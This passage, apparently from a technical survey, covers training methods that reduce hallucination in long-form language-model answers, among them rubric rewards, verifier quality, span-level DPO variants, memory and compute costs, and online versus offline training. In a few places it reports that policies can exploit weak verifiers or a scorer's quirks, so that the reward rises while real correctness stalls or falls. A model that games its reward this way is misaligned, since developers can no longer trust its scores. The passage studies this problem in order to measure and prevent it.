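| None (untrained) | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 | 4.6% |
| Grounding only | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 | 1.6% |
| Grounding, detail and relevance | 49.6% | 0.223 | 8.9 | 2.4% |
| Grounding and rubric | 49.9% | 0.457 | 17.3 | 2.8% |
| Grounding, rubric and relevance | 38.2% | 0.461 | 17.8 | 5.8% |
| Rubric only | 14.9% | 0.528 | 34.5 | 5.6% |

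For this model, adding the rubric to the grounding reward nearly tripled coverage and lowered grounding by about one point, a much better trade-off than the general detail and relevance terms gave. The loss was larger for Qwen3-4B. Its share of error-free answers was 41.2% with the grounding reward alone, but 25.8% with grounding and rubric and 27.3% with all three terms, only a few points above the untrained model's.

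The checklists take work to build. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote one for every question, and a third model merged the two into a list of at most 25 points. The researchers did this for 4,000 training prompts as well as the test sets. For each rollout, the same large judge then had to check every sentence and every point on the list.

#### Better verifiers and audits

How well a rubric works depends on the model that applies it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two verifiers on medical and scientific questions, using the majority vote of a panel of other models as the standard. GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel on 76% to 82% of its verdicts, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%. When the weaker verifier supplied the reward, its reward rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and leveled off. In one comparison, the policy trained with the weaker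 verifier peaked at 0.293 at step 200, while the policy trained with the stronger one was at 0.316 and still improving at the end.

Even the stronger verifier was wrong on 15% to 28% of the points it newly credited during training. That share didn't grow, so the policy apparently wasn't learning to exploit the verifier's mistakes. The improvement requires running a 120-billion-parameter model on every rollout.

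Developers could spend less on audits by applying the expensive check to only some answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports that, on tasks with automatic checks, a language model's reward rose while its correctness fell. A correction based on audits reversed the trend. For long factual answers, the auditor would probably be a person or a slow search-based verifier, and either can leave obscure claims unresolved.

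To defend against elusive errors, DAPO-V also needs labels for how often people notice each error. Five people had to judge every item, and their judgements may not apply to other readers or to text without images.

#### Separating exploration from the answer

*Only Say What You Know* avoids a factuality reward. Its method, calibration-aware generation, teaches a reasoning model to mark each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to build the answer from the reliable steps. The training data come from the model's own reasoning. VeriScore finds the share of supported claims in each step, a threshold turns that share into a label, and GPT-5 rewrites the answer to drop or soften whatever depends on unreliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised factuality, as measured by VeriScore, from 67.8% to 79.8%. GPT-5 judged that 96% of the rewritten answers contained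 nothing new.

Supervised training on these examples raised Qwen3-8B's average F1@K from 65.6% to 69.1%, and further training with a larger model as teacher raised it to 70.6%. Llama 3.1 8B went from 61.5% to 71.8% with the supervised stage alone. As expected, the answers grew longer when the researchers switched unreliable labels to reliable, and shorter when they switched reliable labels to unreliable.

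This approach still shortened Qwen3-8B's answers by 63%, and F1@K can miss some of the lost content because it gives no credit for supported claims beyond $K$. VeriScore produced both the training labels and the final scores, so the model could have learned VeriScore's quirks even without reinforcement learning. Preparing the data requires a search-based check of every reasoning step and a GPT-5 rewrite for each of 5,000 prompts, but developers do this only once.

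A model can learn a shortcut from fixed training data as well as from a reward. More accurate answers tend to be shorter, so a model trained with DPO on pairs chosen for accuracy can learn to prefer short answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues therefore kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 10%. This preserved the level of detail, but the trained model still won only 37.8% of comparisons with the model before DPO.

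## Direct preference optimisation on marked spans

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a scorer or verifier helps to build a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers before training starts, and the policy then learns from that set. Standard DPO compares whole answers, so it dilutes information about individual errors, much as a whole-answer reward does. Several variants therefore apply the loss to marked spans or sentences.

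### From a reward to a loss on pairs

Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual objective, reward minus a KL penalty. For a single prompt $x$, it can be rewritten as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}] \;=\; \beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_r]$$

$$\text{where}\quad \pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

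$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. It does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is $\pi_r$, which multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward.

Suppose the reference model ends the Bush answer with "2008" 60% of the time and "2009" 40% of the time, and the reward is 0 for "2008", the wrong year, and 1 for "2009", the right one. With $\beta=0.5$, the factors are 1 and 7.39, and the optimal policy writes "2009" 83% of the time.

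For real text, $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. DPO avoids it by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

In the example, the first term is 0.37 for "2009" and −0.63 for "2008". The difference is 1, the same as between the original rewards. The Bradley-Terry model needs only this difference, so $Z(x)$ cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. In place of $\pi_r$, DPO puts the policy in training, whose log-ratio for an answer is $\rho(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ is then

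$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)]\big)$$

and training averages it over all pairs. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0 and every pair has a loss of 0.693. Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with more force on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

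The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. With $\beta=0.5$, it falls to 0.535 if the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one a quarter as likely.

### The policy as its own reward model

The quantity $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is an implicit reward. Anyone who has both models can compute it for any answer, and DPO fits it to the preference pairs with the same loss used to train an ordinary reward model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent every reward function compatible with the Bradley-Terry model, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. This term changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy.

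In this sense the policy is its own reward model, but the implicit reward reflects only what the policy learned from the pairs and from earlier training, without any separate check of the facts. If no pair concerns dates of office, the DPO loss provides no signal that "2008" is wrong.

### Making factuality pairs

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) described an early method in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to generate ten biographies for each of 296 people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. FActScore's verifier scored each answer by the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported. They then paired every answer with every other answer to the same prompt and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. This gave 45 pairs per person and 15 per medical question, or about 13,000 pairs per task before excluding ties.

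Another scoring method needs no documents. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as which instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, and the Llama model answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of answers that matched the most common one. This method rewards confidence, so it cannot detect mistakes that a model makes consistently.

For Llama 2, training on the FActScore pairs raised correct facts per biography from 12.2 to 17.1 and cut wrong ones from 5.2 to 2.0. Training on the confidence pairs cut errors almost as much, to 2.1, but also lowered correct facts to 11.3. On medical questions with the older Llama 1, the confidence pairs increased errors from 6.3 to 6.9 per answer.

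Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to create the training pairs and to measure these results, so they also had people check answers from Llama 1. Human ratings confirmed the gain for biographies, where accuracy rose from 58% to 85%. For medical answers, the gain was about 18 points by human ratings and 27 by FActScore. Training also changed the writing style, which GPT-4 judged less conversational on most of the questions tested, and some biographies gave accurate facts out of chronological order.

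#### Choosing which answers to pair

Tian and colleagues used every pair with unequal scores, but later recipes are more selective. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues sample ten answers per prompt, score them with VeriScore, and keep the pair with the largest gap in factual precision. The gap must exceed 10 percentage points, and the length limit described earlier also applies. About 4,000 prompts yielded 3,700 pairs. *FLAME* (2024) discards pairs whose factuality scores differ by less than 0.2 or whose instruction-following scores differ by more than 0.5. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) samples eight answers per question and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring.

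Matching the preferred and rejected answers matters because DPO learns any consistent difference between them, whether or not it relates to truth. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes training on short preferred answers and long rejected ones, many of which were correct. Ordinary DPO shortened the model's answers to about 15 words, because lowering the probability of long correct answers also discouraged giving reasons. The paper's correction overshot, with answers averaging 200 words at the best checkpoint and 382 at the last, and one output repeated a sentence 113 times. *TARS* (2025), on image descriptions, likewise warns that DPO can overfit to frequent phrases and stylistic words.

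*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) starts from existing preference data instead. It uses a yes-or-no factuality label for each answer to correct for cases where preference and factuality conflict.

All these recipes need a scorer or verifier to judge factuality. It runs once over the sampled answers, and developers can then delete it, but its mistakes stay in the dataset. If it accepts a false date, the answer with that date may become the preferred one, and training will make the model more likely to give that date.

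### Why ordinary DPO dilutes the signal

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so DPO gives every token in the preferred answer the same upward push and every token in the rejected answer the same downward push. Suppose two answers have ten sentences each, with one false sentence in the preferred answer and four in the rejected one. DPO makes the false sentence in the preferred answer more likely and the six true sentences in the rejected answer less likely, so it pushes seven of the 20 sentences in the wrong direction.

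The problem is much smaller when the answers share most of their text. If the Bush answer appears once with "2008" and once with "2009", everything before the year has the same probability in both versions and cancels out of the loss. Only the year and any text after it affect the update. The two ways to make DPO more precise are thus to change the loss so that it uses marks on the text and to build pairs that differ only where the error is.

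### M-HalDetect: one set of labels for a scorer and a policy

Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, changed the loss. Their dataset, M-HalDetect, has 16,000 image descriptions, four for each of 4,000 photographs. InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about images, generated the descriptions. Ten annotators, who had to score at least 85% in a training course, marked parts of sentences as accurate, inaccurate or analysis, which covers subjective remarks such as a comment that a street scene captures the vibrancy of urban life. A fourth label marked text that annotators could not judge, and unmarked words counted as accurate.

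#### The FDPO loss

Fine-grained DPO (FDPO) trains the policy directly on these marks and needs no pairs. For a marked span $s$ that follows the prompt and the earlier text $c$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FDPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta k),\qquad k=\begin{cases}\;\;\,\rho & \text{if } s \text{ is accurate}\\ -\rho & \text{if } s \text{ is inaccurate}\end{cases},\qquad \rho=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s\mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s\mid c)}$$

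Neutral spans have no loss. Gunjal and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5, which gives these values:

| Span's probability relative to the reference model | Loss if the span is wrong | Loss if the span is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as high | 0.881 | 0.535 |
| Equal (start of training) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Half | 0.535 | 0.881 |
| One hundredth | 0.095 | 2.398 |

The loss on a wrong span starts at 0.693 and falls to 0.535 once the span's probability has halved. The gradient also shrinks as the span becomes rarer, so training puts less weight on errors that the policy has already stopped making.

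FDPO is better understood as a classification loss built from DPO's log-ratio, because it does not follow from the DPO derivation. In DPO, the $\log Z(x)$ term cancels because the loss compares two answers to the same prompt. FDPO scores each span separately, so the term does not cancel, and the loss in effect assumes that it is zero. FDPO also lacks a rule for balancing accurate spans against inaccurate ones, whereas Li and colleagues built one into BALTO.

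#### The scorer and the results

Gunjal and colleagues used the same annotations to train a copy of InstructBLIP as a scorer that classifies each sentence at its last token. It separated inaccurate sentences from all others with about 79% accuracy. A version that classified parts of sentences reached 84%, but only when it was given the point where each part ended, so it couldn't score new text.

They had InstructBLIP write 16 or 64 descriptions of each image and kept the one the scorer rated best, rather than using the scorer for reinforcement learning. For this they chose a scorer with a separate class for analysis, because the two-class version gave very high ratings to subjective remarks.

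People then marked the errors in descriptions of 50 new images. Accuracy is the share of words, excluding analysis, that were not wrong. Temperature controls the randomness of sampling, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely token.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original InstructBLIP, temperature 0 | 71% |
| FDPO, analysis ignored, temperature 0 | 83% |
| FDPO, analysis ignored, temperature 1 | 75% |
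| FDPO, analysis penalized, temperature 0 | 70% |
| FDPO, analysis penalized, temperature 1 | 58% |
| Best of 16 | 82% |
| Best of 64 | 87% |
| Worst of 64 | 53% |

FDPO cut the share of wrong words from 29% to 17%, a 41% reduction. Choosing the best of 64 descriptions cut it to 13%, a 55% reduction, but the model had to write 64 times as much text for every description it delivered. FDPO doesn't require this extra text after training.

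Penalizing analysis removed the benefit. InstructBLIP often ended its answers with a subjective sentence, and Gunjal and colleagues suspect that making this sentence less likely delayed the end of the answer, so the model kept generating text after it had no accurate details left to add.

With only 50 images, a few bad descriptions could shift these percentages noticeably. The 41% also depends on the temperature. At temperature 1, the trained model still got 25% of words wrong. Nobody tested the original model at that setting, where it might have got more than 29% wrong. The researchers noticed that descriptions had become slightly more generic and perhaps less precise. Their accuracy measure gives no credit for detail, so it would not detect any loss of precision.

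The scorer also worked on text from other models. Using it to choose the best of 16 descriptions raised accuracy from 80.5% to 83.4% for LLaVA and from 47.6% to 70.7% for mPLUG-OWL. The second result is a 44% reduction in wrong words, although the abstract gives 57%.

#### A text version with sentence labels

*FactAlign* applies a similar idea to written answers. Its loss, fKTO, extends Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that needs a good-or-bad label for each answer instead of pairs. GPT-3.5 checks each claim against Wikipedia, and a sentence counts as good only if all its claims are supported. The value of a sentence is then

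$$v=\begin{cases}\lambda_c\,\sigma\big(\beta(\rho-z_0)\big) & \text{if the sentence is good}\\ \lambda_r\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-\rho)\big) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_r$ are weights, and training raises $v$. Unlike FDPO, KTO compares the log-ratio with a reference point $z_0$, which is the policy's average divergence from the reference model. *FactAlign* adds a second loss for the whole answer, based on F1@100, so that the policy has a reason to keep its answers detailed. It also samples and labels new answers in each of three rounds, which means that its verifier cannot be discarded after the first.

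### Corrected segments: RLHF-V

FDPO lowers the probability of "2008" but gives the policy no replacement to learn. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) criticize this in *RLHF-V* and supply the replacements. Annotators corrected the errors in image descriptions and answers for about 1,400 prompts. Responses averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Of the corrections, 41% were to objects, 20% to positions and 17% to numbers.

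The corrected response is the preferred one and the original is rejected. In place of each answer's log-probability, the DPO loss uses a weighted average:

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{t\in K}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+\gamma\sum_{t\in C}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right],\qquad N=|K|+\gamma|C|$$

$K$ contains the tokens that annotators kept, $C$ contains those in corrected segments, and $\gamma=5$. If 10 of 60 tokens are in corrected segments, those 10 carry half the total weight instead of a sixth.

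Yu and colleagues trained Muffin, a model whose language component has 13 billion parameters, and had people mark the hallucinations in 146 responses. The share of responses with a wrong object fell from 33.6% to 21.9%, which is the 34.8% relative reduction that the paper highlights. The share with any kind of hallucination fell proportionally less, by about 26%, from 74.7% to 55.5%. Half of that fall came from supervised training on an existing set of questions about images, which had lowered the figure to 65.1% before the model was trained on the corrections.

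The corrections seem to be efficient training data. A model trained on 200 of them had about the same hallucination rate as one trained on 2,200 rankings of whole answers.

### Severity weighting: HSA-DPO

Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, replace the human annotators with models. GPT-4 and GPT-4V label a small set of sentences with the type of error, a reason, and a severity from 1 (a minor detail) to 3 (an error that changes the reader's understanding of the scene). An open model trained on these labels then finds the errors in new responses, and LLaVA rewrites the responses to remove them. Xiao and colleagues estimate that 16,000 preference pairs cost $600 this way, compared with $1,600 using GPT-4V and $4,800 using human annotators.

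Their method, hallucination severity-aware DPO (HSA-DPO), multiplies the rejected answer's log-ratio by its average severity $S$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HSA}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-S\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Sentences without an error count as zero. A five-sentence response has $S=0.6$ if it contains one major error, and $S=1.2$ if it contains a minor, a moderate and a major error.

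Although the labels are fine-grained, this loss gives every token in the rejected response the same weight, so a serious error in one sentence also increases the penalty on the correct sentences around it. Tokens before the first correction are the same in both versions, but the weight can keep them from cancelling. They get a net upward push when $S$ is below 1 and a net downward push when it is above 1.

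The hallucination rates nevertheless fell sharply. On Object HalBench, which compares the objects in a description with a list of those in the image, the share of LLaVA-1.5's responses that contained a hallucination fell from 46.3% to 5.3%. On AMBER, a similar test, it fell from 36.4% to 13.4%, but the descriptions also mentioned fewer of the objects actually in the image, 47.3% compared with 51.0% before. The abstract gives reductions of 76.3% and 36.1% on the two tests, smaller than the 89% and 63% calculated from these figures.

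### Masking sentences: Mask-DPO

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, work with written answers and keep the usual method of pairing sampled answers. A trained annotator model, ANAH-v2, labels each sentence as correct or hallucinated. The answer with the highest share of correct sentences becomes the preferred one, and the answer with the lowest share is rejected. The loss then ignores the sentences that ordinary DPO would push in the wrong direction:

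$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Mask}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{correct in }y_w}\rho_i\;-\;\beta\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{wrong in }y_l}\rho_j\Big)$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the log-ratio for sentence $i$. In the example with two ten-sentence answers, the policy would learn from nine correct sentences and four false ones, and the other seven would have no effect. Training still penalizes correct words inside a false sentence.

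Gu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 8,046 questions and tested it on 177 others about new topics. The share of correct sentences, as measured with ANAH-v2, rose from 49.2% to 77.5%. FActScore, which they did not use in training, rose only from 19.4% to 25.6% on the same questions. Because they used ANAH-v2 both to select the training pairs and to measure the first gain, FActScore is probably the safer guide to how much factuality improved.

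On biographies, which were not in the training data, factual precision rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. Wrong facts per answer fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but correct facts also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. FactTune, a whole-answer method from Tian and colleagues, reached nearly the same precision (38.0%) on the same base model and kept more correct facts, 15.9 per answer.

The variety of topics mattered more than the number of questions per topic. With a third of the data, training on one question about each of 2,682 topics gave an ANAH-v2 score of 69.0%, while training on three questions about each of 894 topics gave 65.0%.

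### Pairs close to what the policy would write

A pair can be accurate but still hard for the policy to learn from. When Gu and colleagues sampled the answers from a different model, the ANAH-v2 score was 59.4%, compared with 77.5% for the policy's own answers. They also gave the policy a reference document while it wrote the preferred answers but not the rejected ones. Although this should have produced better answers, the trained model scored 39.4%, lower than before training, probably because the policy learned to write as if it had a document when it had none.

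Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, attribute the difficulty to the KL penalty, which is very large for an answer to which the reference model gives almost no probability. Taken literally, their argument applies only to answers with a probability of zero, and language models rarely assign exactly zero to any text, so the experiments are better evidence than the theory.

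OPA-DPO uses GPT-4V to score each sentence for hallucination and make minimal corrections. It then fine-tunes the policy, with supervised training, on the corrected responses and on reference answers from an existing dataset. The resulting model becomes the reference model for DPO. The DPO loss gives more weight to sentences with worse hallucination scores. Ordinary DPO can make a preferred answer less likely than it was at the start, so the loss also includes an anchor that penalizes this.

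On AMBER, 34.7% of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5's descriptions contained a hallucination. Training with 4,800 examples reduced this share to 23.2% after the supervised stage and 11.6% after DPO. Without the supervised stage, the share after DPO was 22.6%. The descriptions also became more cautious, mentioning 47.9% of the objects in the images, down from 51.6%.

### How much the finer loss adds

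Four of these methods have a control run that uses the same data without the fine-grained weights or masks. The table gives hallucination rates, so lower is better.

| Method and measure | Before training | Without the finer loss | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V, responses with any error | 74.7% | 57.5% | 55.5% |
| HSA-DPO, responses with an error (Object HalBench) | 46.3% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| OPA-DPO 7B, responses with an error (AMBER) | 34.7% | 12.6% | 11.6% |
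| Mask-DPO, wrong sentences (ANAH-v2) | 50.8% | 31.6% | 22.5% |
| Mask-DPO, unsupported claims (FActScore) | 80.6% | 76.6% | 74.4% |

The three methods that train on corrected responses keep about 90% or more of their improvement without the finer loss. Some of the differences also come from very few responses. RLHF-V's two-point advantage amounts to three responses out of 146, and ordinary DPO did slightly better on errors in numbers. HSA-DPO's advantage amounts to four descriptions if its test used 300, as Yang, Luo and colleagues' version did.

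Masking made a larger difference, contributing about a third of the improvement by either measure. The way the pairs were made may explain this. A corrected response shares most of its text with the original, so ordinary DPO can already use the difference between them to locate the error. Mask-DPO pairs two separately written answers, which share little text, so the policy depends on the labels to identify which sentences matter. The experiments also differ in many other ways, including the use of images, so this explanation remains untested.

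Detailed feedback seems more valuable for making the preference pairs than for weighting the loss. When Xiao and colleagues trained on coarse feedback from GPT-4V, 17.0% of responses on Object HalBench had a hallucination, compared with 6.7% for ordinary DPO on corrected pairs. When LLaVA rewrote responses without being told where the errors were, the figure was 42.1%, hardly better than before training. Descriptions kept more detail after training on the coarse feedback, mentioning 53.6% of the objects on AMBER, compared with 47.8% after training on corrected pairs.

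The position of an error may also matter. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) reports that hallucinations become more common as image descriptions get longer, and that intervening early limits their spread. None of the losses above gives extra weight to the first error in an answer.

Some newer work builds on fine-grained DPO. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) applies the same token-level DPO to edited responses in every method it compares, so that differences in granularity do not affect the result. FDPO still lacks a comparison with ordinary DPO on the same labels. M-HalDetect has four descriptions of each image, so researchers could run this comparison by pairing the description that has the fewest marked errors with the one that has the most.

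## What a separate reward model costs and what it gains over direct preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning takes labels, memory and engineering work, as well as generating and scoring answers. DPO avoids some of these requirements but moves others to an earlier stage, since building its preference pairs still takes a scorer, a verifier or human judges.

Labels can cost the same for reinforcement learning and DPO, because developers can use the same scorer during reinforcement learning or to choose DPO pairs. Training their own scorer requires labelled answers, which cost from under a cent each with GPT-4o to $1.65 each with crowd workers. An existing verifier needs no new labels, and replacing it with human checkers would be expensive. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cite an estimate of $4 for a person to check one long answer. At that price, checking the roughly 40,000 answers they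 scored to build their DPO pairs would have cost about $160,000.

### Memory

In a common setup, each trained parameter takes about 16 bytes of memory: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy of the parameter and the optimizer's two running averages. A frozen parameter takes 2 bytes. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs 128 GB in training and 16 GB when frozen. The table assumes every model is this size and leaves out activations and the caches that speed up text generation, which can also be large.

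| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | policy and value model, 256 GB | reference model and scorer, 32 GB | 288 GB |
| GRPO | policy, 128 GB | reference model and scorer, 32 GB | 160 GB |
| DPO | policy, 128 GB | reference model, 16 GB | 144 GB |

The scorer takes up less than 6% of PPO's total memory, while the value model takes up 44%. DPO uses only 16 GB less than GRPO, because it doesn't need the scorer.

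Both totals can be lower. LettuceDetect's larger scorer would take less than 1 GB, and GRPO needs no reference model if developers leave out the KL penalty. With DPO, the answers are fixed, so developers can compute the reference model's probabilities once and then unload the model, which lowers the total to 128 GB.

A large verifier takes far more memory than a scorer. A 70-billion-parameter verifier needs about 140 GB per copy, nearly as much as the whole DPO setup, and BALTO's 35-billion-parameter verifier needs about 70 GB. Retraining an 8-billion-parameter scorer to keep up with the policy would take 128 GB, although this could happen between stages of the policy's training.

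### Generating and scoring answers

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates new answers throughout training, and each update has to wait for their scores. Li and colleagues found that their verifier needed about 4 seconds per answer. Computing rewards took about 32% of each training step, which is the most that a faster scorer could have saved. The rest of the step went mainly to generating the answers and updating the policy.

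Scoring would take most of the time if the verifier were slower. The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer because it makes most of its calls one at a time. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by extracting claims from all sentences in one batch, checking the claims in parallel and running many searches at once. These changes save time but don't reduce the number of steps, since each claim still needs a search and a verdict.

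Their experiment also shows that DPO can require more scoring than reinforcement learning. To build the DPO pairs, they sampled and scored 10 answers for each of about 4,000 prompts, or about 40,000 answers in total. GRPO went through the prompts once with 4 answers each, or about 16,000 in total. Scored one after another at five seconds each, the DPO answers would take 56 hours and the GRPO answers 22 hours. At two minutes each, they would take 56 days and 22 days. DPO's advantage is that a slow verifier can finish scoring before training starts, so no GPUs sit idle waiting for it.

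Reinforcement learning needs more scoring than DPO in longer runs, because it has to score new answers throughout training, while a fixed set of DPO pairs needs no further scoring. Goodfire's 300-step run required scores for nearly 10 million repairs. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an online run of 1,500 steps on 1,000 prompts, which went through the prompts about 47 times and generated new answers each time.

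Online training also needs more engineering. Developers have to run one copy of the policy to write answers and another to train, and keep copying the new weights from the second to the first. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also built a web server so that the training machines could send answers to the verifier. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes DPO as more stable than reinforcement learning, but Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO training suddenly diverge until they changed an optimizer setting. In their online runs on mathematics, answers could also collapse to a very short length if the reference model stayed fixed.

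### DPO and GRPO with the same verifier

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, mostly at Meta, ran the most direct comparison of the two approaches on long factual answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering, using 7,000 questions that Llama 4 generated, modelled on real users' requests and existing factual prompts. They used 3,000 questions for supervised training on the most accurate of ten answers to each. They then used the other 4,000 to train the resulting model further with either DPO or GRPO.

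The DPO pairs were the answers with the largest gap in precision, subject to the length limit described earlier. The main GRPO run rewarded precision and relevance, while a second run, described in the section on reward hacking, rewarded only precision. The figures are averages over six benchmarks, and the win rate is against the original Llama model.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
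|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Supervised stage | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Supervised stage, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Supervised stage, then GRPO for precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Supervised stage, then GRPO for precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

DPO and the main GRPO run had nearly equal precision, and each was ahead on three of the six benchmarks. GRPO gave more supported claims and had a higher win rate on all six. The gap in average win rate was 16.6 points.

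Most of that gap probably comes from the relevance term, which had no equivalent in the selection of DPO pairs. Without that term, GRPO's lead in win rate shrank to 5.7 points. Developers could add relevance to DPO by having a judge compare the candidate answers before pairing them, but the researchers did not test this.

The remaining 5.7-point difference does not isolate the effect of the algorithm either. The DPO candidates seem to have come from the original model, prompted with worked examples, rather than from the supervised model that DPO then trained. GRPO learned from the current policy's answers. Each result also seems to come from a single run, so part of the difference could be due to chance.

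GRPO used 72 H100 GPUs, while the DPO run used 16. Of GRPO's 72, 32 were for training, 8 were for writing answers, and 32 were for the verifier, which ran eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B. These counts don't translate directly into costs, because the researchers did not report how long each run took. The DPO count also excludes the hardware used to write and verify its 40,000 candidates.

Online training doesn't reliably preserve quality when the reward measures only factuality. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, the graded VeriScore reward lowered general answer quality more than DPO on VeriScore pairs did.

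### How much fresh answers matter

GRPO differs from ordinary DPO in its loss and in its use of answers sampled during training. To separate these two differences, Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with several versions of DPO. Offline DPO used answers that the model generated before training. Online DPO sampled new answers at every step and immediately turned them into preference pairs. Semi-online DPO updated the copy of the model that generated the answers only every few steps.

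For mathematics, a program checked the final answer. For general instructions, an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a pair. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both test general answer quality. The judge was GPT-4 for the AlpacaEval figures below and GPT-4o for Arena-Hard.

| Training | New weights for the answer writer | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
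|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | never | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | every step | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | every step | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well, and both clearly beat offline DPO. Every method used the same reward model to score answers to general instructions, so having a reward model cannot explain the difference. The improvement came from using it on fresh answers. Updating the answer-generating model every 10 steps achieved most of the improvement. Updating it every 100 steps was enough on mathematics but made training too unstable on general instructions.

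These experiments did not measure hallucination. The reward model also gave higher scores to long answers, and answers grew longer during online training. The researchers used length-adjusted scores to choose which version of each model to evaluate, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

#### TruthRL

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, compared how offline and online training affect hallucination, but with short answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions with web pages as evidence. Their online method uses GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. Llama 3.3 70B judges whether each answer is correct by comparing it with a reference.

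To build the DPO pairs, the researchers sampled 256 responses to each question. If all were wrong, they treated the question as beyond the model's knowledge and paired "I don't know" with a wrong answer. Otherwise they paired a correct answer with a wrong one. Iterative DPO repeated this process in each round with the newly trained model.

The table gives averages over four question sets. Truthfulness is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. The shares of correct answers and abstentions were calculated from the published truthfulness and hallucination rates.

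| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | −16.4 |
| Offline DPO | 41.0% | 51.1% | 7.9% | −10.1 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 44.3% | 48.7% | 7.0% | −4.4 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 45.6% | 45.7% | 8.7% | −0.1 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 44.3% | 31.7% | 24.0% | 12.6 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 40.8% | 42.8% | 16.4% | −2.0 |
| TruthRL (online GRPO) | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 25.6 |

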